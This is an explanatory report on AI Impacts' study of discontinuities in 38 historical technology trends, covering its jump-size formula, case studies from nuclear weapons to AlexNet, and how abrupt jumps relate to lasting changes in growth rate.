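# Smooth trends, changes in growth rate and the base rate of abrupt jumps in AI Impacts' technology data

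## How AI Impacts measured jumps in 38 technology trends

AI Impacts is a research group that gathers evidence about the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2015 and 2020, its researchers collected historical records of technological progress and looked for discontinuities, or jumps, in which a technology advanced far beyond what its past progress suggested. They measured progress with metrics such as the height of the tallest building, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the ratings of chess programs. The record of one metric over time is a trend, and the study covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

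Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, carried out the study with Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo. She introduced the idea in January 2015. AI Impacts published its main account of the results, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), in February and last revised it substantially in April 2020. Methods varied over those years, and in 2019 the team reviewed the cases to make them more consistent. Grace summarised the findings in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). She first gives the number of trends as 37 and later as 38, the number AI Impacts uses in its statistics.

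The researchers wanted to know whether AI would approach human-level ability gradually or in a leap. They planned to base a starting estimate on the record of other technologies, then adjust it using evidence specific to AI. Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, wrote that the answer also determines which other evidence is worth collecting. If AI advances by the steady continuation of existing processes, a forecaster can extrapolate from current rates or watch how quickly machines replace workers, but those indicators are much less informative if it advances abruptly. The question also matters politically because, according to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities), one party could arguably gain a decisive advantage over all others only if some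 large jump occurred.

### Choosing the trends

AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions of technological changes that might have been abrupt. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says that many came from questions on Facebook and Quora, personal contacts and a bounty, and that the researchers found others by searching for images of steep graphs. The bounty paid roughly $50 to $500 for a good example, with more for changes that were large, sudden and broad in scope. When AI Impacts made the offer, it knew of only two good examples: nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at much warmer temperatures than earlier superconductors.

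Many suggestions named an invention, so a researcher had to find something to measure. The cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, might have changed how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, or the number of injuries among workers. The team chose metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which it could find data, and the availability of data often decided the choice. It excluded metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and metrics nearly identical to ones in which it had already found a jump. It also excluded first steps from zero, such as a scooter brand making its first scooter, because every metric that begins at zero has one and the study's measure counts it as infinitely many years of progress.

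Around fifty suggestions remained unexamined or half finished. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (Filan, 2021), Grace recalled that some had arrived after the team was already overwhelmed and that others lacked usable data. The researchers picked trends that looked likely to jump, so AI Impacts treats its counts as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

### Computing the size of a jump

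AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years earlier the progress arrived than the past trend predicted. For each new point in a record, a researcher first decides what shape the trend had up to then, usually linear (growing by the same amount every year) or exponential (growing by the same percentage). The team generally counted curves that do not bend upward as linear, and leaned toward exponential in doubtful cases. The researcher then calculates the past rate by dividing the change between the first and last points of the relevant stretch by the number of years. The team did not fit a line through all the points, so the rate depends heavily on where the researcher starts the stretch.

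The size of the jump, D, follows from one line of arithmetic:

D = (new value − last value) / past rate − years elapsed

AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that had been rising by 2 units a year and was at 600 units when last measured, five years ago. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the development came 95 years early.

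For an exponential trend the same sum works on logarithms:

D = (log of new value − log of last value) / past yearly rise in the log − years elapsed

Growth by a constant percentage adds a constant amount to the logarithm each year, so dividing by that amount again gives a number of years. For a rising metric, the exponential formula always gives a smaller jump than the linear formula does for the same points. Because the team favored exponentials, it was somewhat harder for a development to qualify. Fitting an even steeper curve can eliminate a jump altogether.

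Because the formula subtracts the years elapsed, stagnation followed by catch-up does not count as a jump. Suppose the metric in the example had stayed at 600 for a century and then risen to 800 in a day. The formula gives 200 / 2 − 100 = 0, because the metric has only returned to its earlier trend line. This is a sensible way to test whether a technology got ahead of its long-run trend, though it leaves out some events that would feel very sudden to the people living through them.

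The team also reassessed the past trend at every point, so the standard for a jump changes as data are added. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year from the discovery of superconductivity in 1911 to 1986. In 1987 the ceramic YBa2Cu3O7 raised the record from 35 to 93 kelvin, which AI Impacts scored as a jump of 140 years. The next record, 105 kelvin, would have scored 29 years at the old rate. But by then the average included the 1987 jump and was near 1.2 kelvin a year, so the new record scored only ten years.

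When a metric appeared to have entered a faster phase, the researchers started a new trend at the third point. They kept the old expectation after one jump and adopted the new pace only after two in a row. A lasting acceleration will therefore tend to produce one or two jumps at its beginning, after which the faster progress counts as normal.

AI Impacts assessed a new data point only if there were at least two earlier ones, because fewer would not give a trend to compare it with. Where sources gave a range, the team recorded the low end, and where it knew only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, it used 2015. The definition is also somewhat loose about what counts as a single step. Grace acknowledged this to Filan and said the team was willing to look at progress over whatever short interval suited the case.

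Sometimes the researchers could work around missing data. They had no long record of the world's largest ships, but they had one for the largest warships of the British Royal Navy. Three years before the steamship SS Great Eastern, the largest ship in the world was only about 4% bigger than the largest of these warships. So the overall trend could not have been much steeper than the naval one, and the Great Eastern came around 400 years earlier than the naval trend predicted.

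### Moderate, large and robust jumps

AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it is worth at least 10 years of progress at the previous rate. A moderate discontinuity is worth 10 to 100 years, and a large one is worth at least 100.

A jump can score high in years even if nothing remarkable happened. Lincoln Cathedral in England reached 160 metres in 1311, and the Washington Monument exceeded it by only about 9 metres, or 6%, in 1884. In AI Impacts' data, the height of the tallest structures had grown by little more than a centimetre a year since 10,000 BC, so 9 metres amounted to almost 680 years of progress. Subtracting the 573 years between the two buildings leaves a large jump of 106 years.

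To filter out such cases, Grace used her own judgment to decide whether each jump was a clear departure from a well-formed past trend. Jumps that passed this test are called robust discontinuities. When the earlier record is noisy, short or sparse, a new point off the trend line is not very surprising. She judged 20 of the 88 jumps of ten years or more to be robust, and 14 of the 39 large ones. A single event can produce jumps in several metrics, as the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic did for the speed of both passengers and military payloads. The 14 large robust jumps came from ten events.

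### Nuclear weapons

One of the ten is the arrival of nuclear weapons, which was also among the first cases the group studied. The metric is relative effectiveness, the mass of TNT that would produce the same explosion as one unit of mass of the explosive. Gunpowder, the earliest known explosive, had a value of about 0.5 in 800. By 1942 the best conventional explosive, hexanitrobenzene, had reached 1.85. Fat Man, one of the first atomic bombs, had a value of around 4,500 in 1945.

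AI Impacts treated the earlier progress as exponential. Between 800 and 1942 relative effectiveness doubled slightly less than twice, or about once every 600 years. The step from 1.85 to 4,500 is a little over eleven doublings, which would have taken about 6,800 years at the old pace. Subtracting the three years that actually passed barely changes this, and AI Impacts rounds the result to 7,000 years. In 2015 Grace used an earlier version of the estimate and put the figure at about 6,000 years. Grace wrote that a weight of explosive that could destroy one tree stump in the year 800 could destroy a little over three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later.

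The jump is still large when other trends are fitted to the earlier data. Measured against a linear trend through the same points, it equals millions of years of progress. Measured against an exponential trend that leaves out gunpowder, it equals more than three thousand years, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. The researchers left out many improvements between 800 and 1942, but they checked that no explosive before Fat Man was more effective than hexanitrobenzene. If anything, their figure understates the jump, because they divided the bomb's power by the weight of the whole device but counted only the weight of the explosive for conventional materials.

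People often attribute the jump to the nuclear chain reaction, which needs a critical mass of material and so cannot start small. AI Impacts puts more weight on the fact that atomic nuclei hold vastly more energy than chemical bonds. Grace also mentions the scale of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb. It cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

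The result is quite different when the metric is cost. AI Impacts estimated that each additional bomb of Fat Man's type cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars. Spreading the development costs over the nine bombs built by the end of a 1946 test series raises the figure to about $111,000. TNT cost around $10,500 a ton, so on these numbers the first nuclear weapons were no cheaper than TNT for the same explosive power. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, and the team did not have a long enough series of prices to calculate whether there was a jump. Some accounts of why progress should be continuous apply much more strongly to cost-effectiveness than to explosive power per kilogram, and nuclear weapons are a clear exception to continuity only in power per kilogram.

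The other nine events that Grace (2020) lists are the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt (about 2650 BC, structure height), the Great Eastern (1858, ship size), the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables (1858 and 1866, speed of a short message), Germany's long-range Paris Gun (1918, altitude), the first non-stop transatlantic flight (1919, crossing speed), the George Washington Bridge in New York (1931, span length), the first intercontinental ballistic missile (1957, speed of a military payload across the Atlantic) and YBa2Cu3O7 (1987, superconducting temperature). Grace had corrected enough mistakes to assume that others remained. She would not have been surprised if more work changed one or two entries, but she would have been if it added or removed more than three.

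## Trends in which no jump was found

Twenty of the 38 trends contain a jump of ten years or more, which leaves 18 without one. AI Impacts does not list the 18 on its project page, so the table below is reconstructed from the individual case studies. It matches the published totals if ship size counts as four trends (tonnage and displacement, each for naval ships and for ships in general).

| Metric | Largest departure from the past trend |
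|---|---|
| Telecommunications, all technologies, 1840–2015 | under 10 years (27 on an exponential trend) |
| Telecommunications, optical fibre only, 1975–2000 | under 10 years |
| Capacity of transatlantic cables, 1956–2018 | under 10 years |
| Particle energy in accelerators | under 10 years |
| Centre-of-mass energy in accelerators | under 10 years |
| Lorentz factor in accelerators | under 10 years |
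| Rating of the best chess program, 1984–2018 | 4 years |
| US deaths from syphilis, 1916–2015 | 5 years |
| US syphilis cases, 1941–2008 | 4 years |
| Error rate in image recognition, 2010–2012 | 3 to 6 years |
| Land speed record | under 10 years on a single straight line |
| Effectiveness of syphilis treatment | not measured |
| Full cost of syphilis treatment to the patient | not measured |
| Firing rate of guns | not measured |
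| Cost-effectiveness of explosives | not measured |
| Real price of books in England | data too poor to judge |
| Cost of ginning a given value of cotton | not measured |
| Delay of a light pulse | 1994 not judged, under 10 years afterwards |

The researchers had a series of measurements for each of the first eleven trends. For the other seven, they mostly lacked the data needed to detect a jump, so those seven are weak evidence that progress was smooth.

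### Telecommunications

Engineers often rate a communication line by its bandwidth-distance product, which is bits per second multiplied by distance, because increasing one usually means reducing the other. Optical fibre, which came into use in the 1970s and 1980s, looked like a possible jump in this metric. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) examines three records.

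The bandwidth-distance product of optical fibre followed a single exponential trend from 1975 to 2000, and no development came more than ten years ahead of it. AI Impacts also estimated the capacity of transatlantic cables from 1956 to 2018, mainly from data on Wikipedia, and again found no jump of more than ten years. Capacity grew unusually fast between 1996 and 2001, then stagnated for about 15 years. AI Impacts guesses that heavy investment during the dot-com bubble explains both.

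The third record covers all technologies from 1840 to 2015. The team read it off a chart that Govind Agrawal published in a 2016 history of optical communication. Agrawal treated the data as two periods of exponential growth. Under that model, fibre arrived 27 years early, and the next two or three developments may also be jumps, depending on where one divides the series.

AI Impacts chose a double exponential instead. When a quantity grows double exponentially, its logarithm rises by a constant percentage each year rather than a constant amount, so the quantity's own percentage growth gets faster and faster:

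x(t) = exp(a · exp(bt))

The researchers plotted the logarithm of Agrawal's figures on a logarithmic axis, where a double exponential appears as a straight line. The points fitted a straight line well, so the researchers preferred the double exponential. No development was more than ten years ahead of that curve.

One weakness of this argument is that the straight line runs through the whole series, including fibre and everything after it, while the study usually compares each development only with what came before. An engineer in 1975 may not have had enough points to see the curve. Other evidence still supports the conclusion. Agrawal's chart shows only the broad types of system and omits improvements within each type. The most advanced coaxial cable system of 1975 carried 274 megabits per second with repeaters about 1 km apart, and the first commercial fibre system carried 45 megabits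 per second with repeaters up to 10 km apart. Multiplying speed by repeater spacing gives 274 for coaxial cable and 450 for fibre, a ratio of about 1.6. The researchers allowed for a factor of two at most, which they estimated as about six years of progress at the coaxial era's 11% annual growth. The transatlantic record also includes the change from copper to fibre around 1980, and it shows no jump even on an ordinary exponential trend.

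Since January 2023, AI Impacts has warned that this case study contains errors it has not yet corrected, though it thinks they probably do not affect the overall conclusion. It does not identify the errors, so the 27 years should be treated as approximate.

### How the choice of curve affects the count

The telecommunications case is an exception, because AI Impacts does not usually look for curves that fit better than a line or an exponential. It used only those two shapes for ships, even though it knew of a curve that would have removed most of the jumps.

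The largest ships of the Royal Navy grew roughly along a hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity at a fixed date, here the late 1860s. Measured against this curve, neither naval trend has a jump of more than ten years, and the SS Great Eastern's lead shrinks from around 400 years to 11 or 13. Grace notes that the lead could hardly have been larger, because the curve predicted ships of unlimited size about that many years later. No such ships appeared, and by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the Great Eastern for about forty years. A hyperbola can therefore fit past data closely and still forecast poorly, which is a reason to be wary of the double exponential too.

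Whether the land speed record shows a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the data. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* reports no jump with a single straight line, but four jumps of between 12 and 25 years with several shorter lines.

These choices change the overall count only slightly. Using an exponential for telecommunications and several lines for land speed would raise the number of trends with a jump from 20 to 22. Using a hyperbola for naval ships would lower it to 18. The choices affect the size of an individual jump far more, as with the Great Eastern.

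Grace also found that jumps were more common in trends whose shape changed over time. Ten trends looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and all ten had jumps. The 20 trends that kept one shape were about half as likely to have any. Some of this difference probably comes from the method, since a big jump is itself a reason for a researcher to reclassify the trend.

### Particle accelerators

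Accelerators drive charged particles to very high speeds, usually for physics experiments. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) covers particle energy, centre-of-mass energy (the energy a collision makes available for producing new particles) and the Lorentz factor (a particle's total energy divided by its energy at rest). The researchers treated each metric as a single exponential trend and found no jump of more than ten years in any of them.

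All three series come from one chart in the slides of a Cornell University physics course. For each accelerator, the chart gives the energy a particle would need to match the accelerator's actual collisions by hitting a stationary proton. Rick Korzekwa used special relativity to calculate all three metrics from that energy.

The link between the charted number and the centre-of-mass energy is especially close. If a particle of energy E hits a stationary proton whose rest energy is M, and E is much larger than M, the centre-of-mass energy is approximately √(2EM), so its logarithm is half the logarithm of E plus a constant. This halves both a new machine's gain on the logarithmic scale and the past yearly rate, so a machine that came five years early in one metric would come five years early in the other. The Lorentz factor adds a little more information because it depends on the type of particle,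 but the three accelerator trends are much closer to one finding than to three. Any mistake in the chart would also affect all of them.

### Chess programs

The Swedish Chess Computer Association runs thousands of games between chess programs on standard hardware and publishes the programs' Elo ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the top rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The researchers copied these ratings from Wikipedia without verifying them.

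AI Impacts assumed a linear trend in Elo. This amounts to exponential growth in a program's odds against a fixed opponent, because each equal gain in Elo multiplies those odds by the same factor.

The largest deviation was four years, in 2008. Grace remarks that the record is so smooth that even this stands out. That year, the association moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz computer with 256 MB of memory to a 2.4 GHz computer with 2 GB, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook the previous leader, Rybka 2.3.1. Grace had tried to separate the effects of the hardware and the new program in a 2013 report on progress in algorithms. Two other rating lists also rose sharply around that time without a change in hardware, so the software must have contributed. The Swedish record rose about 120 points more than the others did, which is roughly how much the average program on the Swedish list gained.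 The new hardware probably accounts for that difference.

The ratings cover software on ordinary machines. They do not include Deep Blue, the purpose-built IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, so they cannot show whether Deep Blue was a jump.

### Penicillin and syphilis

Doctors first treated a patient with penicillin in 1941, and American companies began mass-producing it between 1942 and 1944. It soon became the preferred drug for syphilis, and historians generally credit it with the steep fall in syphilis that followed. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) looks for a jump in four metrics: deaths, cases, the effectiveness of treatment and its total burden on the patient, including expense, side effects and time.

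US deaths from syphilis fell rapidly in the 1940s. But the largest deviation from the earlier trend, a drop worth five years of progress, came around 1940, and in June 1942 there was still only enough American-made penicillin to treat ten people. The only cause the researchers could suggest besides penicillin was a national campaign against syphilis, which US Surgeon General Thomas Parran had launched in 1938 with testing, treatment and a network of clinics. They found the timing of the drop strange enough to wonder whether they had misunderstood something.

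Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years. The biggest yearly change, in 1944, equalled four years of progress, but the data start in 1941, so they cover only three years of earlier trend. In 1943 cases rose by about as much as they fell in any of the following years, which makes it hard to distinguish an effect of penicillin from the usual variation.

Deaths and cases might have fallen gradually just because a new drug takes time to spread, so the researchers also asked whether penicillin was a much better treatment for individual patients. They relied on a 1962 review by the physician R. R. Willcox. Before penicillin, doctors gave injections of arsenic and bismuth compounds for about a year, and reported cure rates were above 90% among patients who finished. Early penicillin treatment took about eight days. In the United States, 85% of patients treated before May 1944 had negative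 blood tests after 11 months, though the figure later fell to 60%. By these figures, penicillin was no more likely than the older treatment to cure a patient who completed the course.

The treatments differed in how many patients completed them. Perhaps only a quarter of patients received a curative dose of arsenic and bismuth, because the course was so long and the side effects were serious and sometimes fatal. Nearly all could receive a curative dose of penicillin. Multiplying the completion and cure rates gives around 23 cures for every 100 patients who began the older treatment, and around 85 for penicillin at its early success rate. The comparison is rough, since the sources may not define a cure in the same way, but it suggests a large improvement that the cure rate among those who finished does not capture.

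Whether that improvement was a jump depends on the progress before it, which had also been fast. Until 1910, doctors usually treated patients with mercury. The treatment could last for years, killed many patients and did not obviously help. Salvarsan, the arsenic drug that replaced mercury, was so much better that people called it the "magic bullet". AI Impacts tentatively concludes that penicillin was not a large jump in the full cost of treatment, but had no numerical series to test this.

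### AlexNet

AlexNet, a neural network (a program that learns from examples), won the 2012 round of ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling images. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while all its rivals that year and every entrant in 2010 and 2011 mislabelled at least 25%.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* nevertheless scores AlexNet's result as a jump of only three to six years. The contest had existed for just two years, so the shape of the earlier trend was completely ambiguous, and the researchers tried assuming a linear trend in three different measures. AlexNet was three years ahead of the trend in the error rate itself, four years ahead in its logarithm and six years ahead in its reciprocal (one divided by the error rate). They thought linear trends in the logarithm and the reciprocal were more plausible, because cutting the error rate from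 50% to 49% is presumably easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

The result is fragile because the past rate is calculated from a single year's improvement. On the reciprocal scale, AlexNet's gain equalled about seven years of progress, or six after subtracting the one year that had passed. If the improvement between 2010 and 2011 had been half as large, the same gain would have equalled about 14 years, and AlexNet would have counted as a jump of 13 years. It is fair to conclude that AlexNet did not break a well-established trend, but only because none existed yet. Chess and image recognition are the only AI trends among the 38, and Grace cautions that two are not very many.

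### Seven trends with too little data

Grace says in a note that seven trends fitted neither a line nor an exponential, usually because data were too hard to find. For these, the team mostly asked whether one particular development could plausibly have been a jump, and it scored none of the seven as having one. Grace does not name them, but six are fairly clear from the case studies: the effectiveness and the full cost of syphilis treatment, the firing rate of guns, the cost-effectiveness of explosives, the price of books and the cost of ginned cotton. The seventh is probably the delay of a light pulse.

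For guns, the evidence does point toward gradual progress. AI Impacts' *Effects of breech loading rifles on historic trends in firearm progress* (2020) examines whether rifles loaded from the rear of the barrel fired much faster than earlier weapons. It reports about six rounds a minute for the British Ferguson rifle of 1777 and the Prussian needle gun of 1841. By the time of the Ferguson, well-trained British soldiers were already firing muskets at about four rounds a minute, and some expensive, fragile revolvers predated it. As with the cost of explosives, the researchers did not have enough data to plot a trend.

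Whether the fall in book prices after the invention of the printing press counts as a jump depends on when the past trend begins. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* uses an English price series that has only 32 quotations before 1450. Prices fell sharply after the press was invented, but they seem to have fallen sharply about a century earlier too, perhaps because paper replaced parchment. If the past trend begins after the arrival of paper, the fall after printing was a jump under a wide range of assumptions, but if it begins earlier, printing may just have continued a long decline.

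AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* relies on indirect evidence, because the researchers did not collect figures on the cost of ginning a given value of cotton. Most plantations had a gin of Whitney's type within five years of its invention in 1793, yet some growers kept using the older foot-powered gin for at least sixty years. American cotton production was already growing very fast before 1793 and continued on much the same path. Whitney's gin also damaged the fibre, though it could process a variety of cotton that was easier to grow. The researchers doubted that the gin produced a large jump in cost, but thought it might have produced a moderate one.

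Physicists can slow a pulse of light by sending it through specially prepared material, and the pulse delay is how long the material holds it back. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in slow light technology* (2020) says that a 1994 experiment with hot gas may have been a very large jump, but the team declined to judge it because the estimates for earlier years were so uncertain. The team found no jump of more than ten years after that experiment.

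So at least three of these seven trends may well contain a jump that the researchers could not confirm. The gaps are also worst for cost-effectiveness, where some arguments for gradual progress are strongest. Grace counts only three metrics in the study that approximate an activity's overall value after costs. None showed a jump, but she notes that they were particularly hard to measure, so the team was more likely to miss a jump in them.

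### Famous inventions

Grace observes that innovations with a reputation for being important often turned out not to be jumps. Penicillin is one example, and Whitney's cotton gin is a partial one. Whitney's gin probably was a moderate jump in the weight of cotton a worker could clean in a day, worth 10 to 25 years of progress, but the data are too noisy for her to call the jump robust. Two much less famous gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear in the same data as jumps of more than a thousand years each, though AI Impacts suspects that it may be missing the steps in between.

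Grace does not think fame and abruptness are unrelated, since nuclear weapons have both, but she had not checked the pattern systematically. The printing press shows how an invention can be famous without being abrupt. AI Impacts calculated that the number of books produced per century jumped by 180 years around 1500, but also by 161 years in 900 and 134 years in 1200, long before printing. Grace thinks the clearer effect of the press was faster growth in book production from then on.

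## Trends whose growth rate changed, and how often a jump came with it

Book production is one of several trends in which the lasting change was in the pace of progress. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change in growth rate at least once. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She inferred that, if the relationship is real, people who see a jump should consider further fast progress much more likely. But she called this a quick observation that needed checking before anyone relied on it, and said her numbers might be a bit off because the team had not measured the changes carefully.

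### Rates before and after

Grace does not list the 15 trends. AI Impacts' case studies describe a marked change in growth rate for five, which illustrate the evidence behind the finding.

Wheel-driven cars held the land speed record until 1963, when jet-propelled cars arrived. AI Impacts calculates that the record was rising by 1.8 mph a year shortly before jet cars arrived, and by 164 mph a year from the second jet car, in 1964, through 1965, a period of less than two years.

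The growth rate of the airspeed record changed with the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet that raised the record from about 822 to 1,132 mph in 1956. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* counts this as a jump of 19 years of progress at the previous rate. The record rose by an average of 16 mph a year up to the last one before the Delta 2, and by 129 mph a year from that earlier record until 1965.

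The highest known superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until 1986 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*. The jump of 1987, equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, came at the start of the faster period. The accepted theory had seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, so few physicists probably expected the copper-based ceramics that exceeded this limit. Grace calls this a striking example of a technology that brings a new rate of progress more than a single jump.

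Published growth rates for light intensity differ. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* reports that the intensity of the brightest artificial light grew by about 0.4% a year from 424 BC to 1943 and by about 190% a year from 1943 to 2008. Grace gives about 0.5% and 90%. Her second figure is much more plausible. Over 65 years, 190% annual growth would multiply intensity by about 10^30, while 90% would multiply it by about 10^18. The same case study reports that the best lasers are about 10^16 times as intense as the light source of 1943. The 190% figure probably comes from misreading a yearly multiplication by 1.9, which is 90% growth, as 190% growth.

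That source was the argon flash, in which an explosion sends a shock wave through argon gas and makes it glow. Scientists on the Manhattan Project developed it for high-speed photography. AI Impacts scores it as a jump of about 1,000 years, but the earlier record is so sparse that Grace did not judge the jump robust. Lasers, first demonstrated in 1960, account for the rest of the growth.

European book production doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards. For each date in its data, AI Impacts counts the books made in the previous hundred years. The dates are 100 years apart up to 1500 and 50 years apart after that. Besides the 180-year jump in 1500, it finds a 138-year jump in 1550. The early figures are weak because historians estimated the number of manuscripts by applying many large corrections to a surviving sample.

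### How faster growth can register as a jump

Part of the link between jumps and rate changes follows from the way AI Impacts measures jumps. Suppose a metric has been rising by r1 a year, then starts rising smoothly by r2 a year, and the next record comes t years after the last one. The gain is r2 × t, and AI Impacts' formula for the size of a jump reduces to:

D = t × (r2 / r1 − 1)

For exponential trends, r1 and r2 are the yearly rises in the logarithm, and r2/r1 is the old doubling time divided by the new one. Although no leap has occurred in this example, D reaches ten years whenever the gap between records is long enough. The gap needed is ten years if the rate doubles and just over one year if it rises tenfold.

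The table compares this calculation with the jumps that AI Impacts measured. It assumes that the new rate began immediately after the previous record.

| Record | Growth before and after | Years since previous record | Jump from the new rate alone | Measured jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed, 1956 | 16 and 129 mph a year | about 0.5 | 4 years | 19 years |
| Superconducting temperature, 1987 | 0.41 and 5.7 kelvin a year | 1 | 13 years | 140 years |
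| Light intensity, 1943 | 0.4–0.5% and 90% a year | 7 | 900 to 1,100 years | about 1,000 years |
| Book production, 1500 | doubling in 104 and 43 years | 100 | 142 years | 180 years |
| Book production, 1550 | doubling in 104 and 43 years | 50 | 71 years | 138 years |

For books, the new rate alone would produce most of the jump in 1500 and about half of the one in 1550. Gutenberg invented his press around 1439, so the faster growth cannot have covered the whole century before 1500, and 142 years is an upper bound. For light, the new rate could account for the entire jump. The argon flash lies roughly where it would if the later growth rate had begun with the previous record, a mercury arc lamp of 1936. With so few points, nobody can tell whether the flash was a true leap or an early point on a fast, smooth curve.

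Airspeed and superconductors, however, did jump and then kept rising quickly. Airspeed records came so close together that the new growth rate accounts for only about four years of the Delta 2's 19-year jump. For it to account for ten, the gap between records would have had to be about 1.4 years. In superconductors, the new rate accounts for less than a tenth of the jump.

Land speed is the opposite case, with a huge change in growth rate but no jump. Jet cars broke the record repeatedly, often within weeks or months, and the calculation compares each new record only with the one before. At 164 mph a year, a month's progress is about 14 mph. That equals between seven and eight years of progress at the earlier rate of 1.8 mph a year, and a gap of about six weeks would be enough to reach ten years. But AI Impacts' main calculation uses the average rate over the record's whole history, which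 includes much faster periods than the years just before the jets. If that average were 5 mph a year, for example, a month's progress would equal less than three years, and reaching ten years would take nearly four months.

Dividing the record into shorter trends reveals the four jumps mentioned earlier, the first two made by early jet cars. Recording the speed only once a year would also have tended to produce jumps. At the illustrative baseline of 5 mph a year, one year at the jet-age pace would count as a jump of about 32 years. So whether an acceleration comes with a jump depends partly on how often people set records and how many of those records survive. Old, sparse series will tend to show jumps alongside accelerations even where progress was smooth.

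The measurements can also create the link in a second way. AI Impacts usually begins the later period at the record just before the jump, so the jump itself raises the later growth rate. If airspeed had gone back to growing by 16 mph a year immediately after the Delta 2, the average for the decade would still have been almost 50 mph a year, three times the old rate. But growth in both airspeed and superconductor temperatures sped up even when the jump is left out. Without the Delta 2's own gain, the later airspeed rate falls only from 129 to about 100 mph a year. Without the 58-kelvin jump of 1987, the later superconductor rate, which apparently covers 1986 to 2015, falls from 5.7 to around 4 kelvin a year, still more than nine times the rate before 1986.

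### Why a jump and faster growth might go together

Grace describes a process that could produce both a change in growth rate and a jump. A new kind of technology may improve steadily for years while it is still worse than the old kind, or while something prevents it from competing. Once it takes the record, the record follows its faster trend. If the new technology simply overtakes the old one, the growth rate changes without a jump. If some threshold has kept it out for a while, it may already be far ahead when it enters, which would make the record jump.

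Aircraft crossing the Atlantic fit the second description. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 mph. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But planes first had to be able to fly about 1,600 miles, and they kept getting faster in the meantime. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner.

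A forecaster who took the 1919 flight as a sign of faster progress would have been right. With aircraft, the record for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic rose from 106 knots in 1919 to 288 knots in 1945, an average of 7 knots a year. AI Impacts calculates the size of the jump as 351 years, which implies that ships had been gaining only about 0.2 knots a year.

### Counting trends rather than jumps

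Of the fifteen trends whose growth rate changed, fourteen had a change that coincided with a jump. A forecaster who has just seen a jump instead needs the share of jumps that lead to lasting faster growth, which Grace's count does not provide.

In her figures, 20 of the 38 trends contain a jump, and 14 of those 20 (70%) had a sharp rate change that coincided with a jump. Only one other trend had a sharp rate change, so at most 1 of the 18 trends without a jump had one. Seven of those 18 had too little data to show either a jump or a rate change. Leaving them out gives at most 1 in 11, which is still far below 70%.

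Land speed is probably the one exception, because its growth rate changed very sharply without a jump on AI Impacts' main calculation. If so, dividing its record into shorter trends would remove the exception and make the count 15 out of 15. The spurt in transatlantic cable capacity between 1996 and 2001 also came without a jump, so counting it as a sharp change would add an exception. Bridges are harder still to classify. The longest span grew by 0.25 feet a year before 1826 and by 35 feet a year afterwards, but *AI Impacts historic trends in technological progress*, a collection of the case summaries, reports no clear turning point. A hundredfold acceleration may therefore fall outside Grace's category of sharp changes because it was not abrupt enough. Grace also asks whether the apparently sudden changes in fact built up slowly.

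The 38 trends are also not fully independent. Four of the 20 with jumps concern the height of structures, four the size of ships and three the speed of Atlantic crossings, and trends within each group share many of the same events. The 14 cases in which a jump coincided with a change in growth rate might come from as few as six separate histories.

Between 14 and 82 of the 88 jumps, or 16% to 93%, came with a change in growth rate. Each of the 14 trends had at least one jump that coincided with a rate change, and each of the other six had at least one that did not. The true share is probably well below 93%, because some trends had many jumps. The tonnage of Royal Navy ships had eleven between 1637 and 1876, and its growth rate can hardly have changed sharply at every one.

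### Whether the faster growth lasted

Even a jump that comes with a change in growth rate may be a poor guide to growth in later decades. The tallest structures took about seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres. Then the Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, from the Pyramid of Djoser at 62.5 metres to one of 146.5 metres. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* counts the first two as jumps of about 9,000 and 1,000 years. Grace regards the first jump as merely the start of a change in growth rate.

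Record building heights kept rising quickly for about a hundred years after the Pyramid of Djoser was finished. Nobody then built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, and nobody beat the tallest pyramid by more than 20% until the Eiffel Tower in 1889. What looks like a change in growth rate over a century therefore looks like a brief burst over a millennium.

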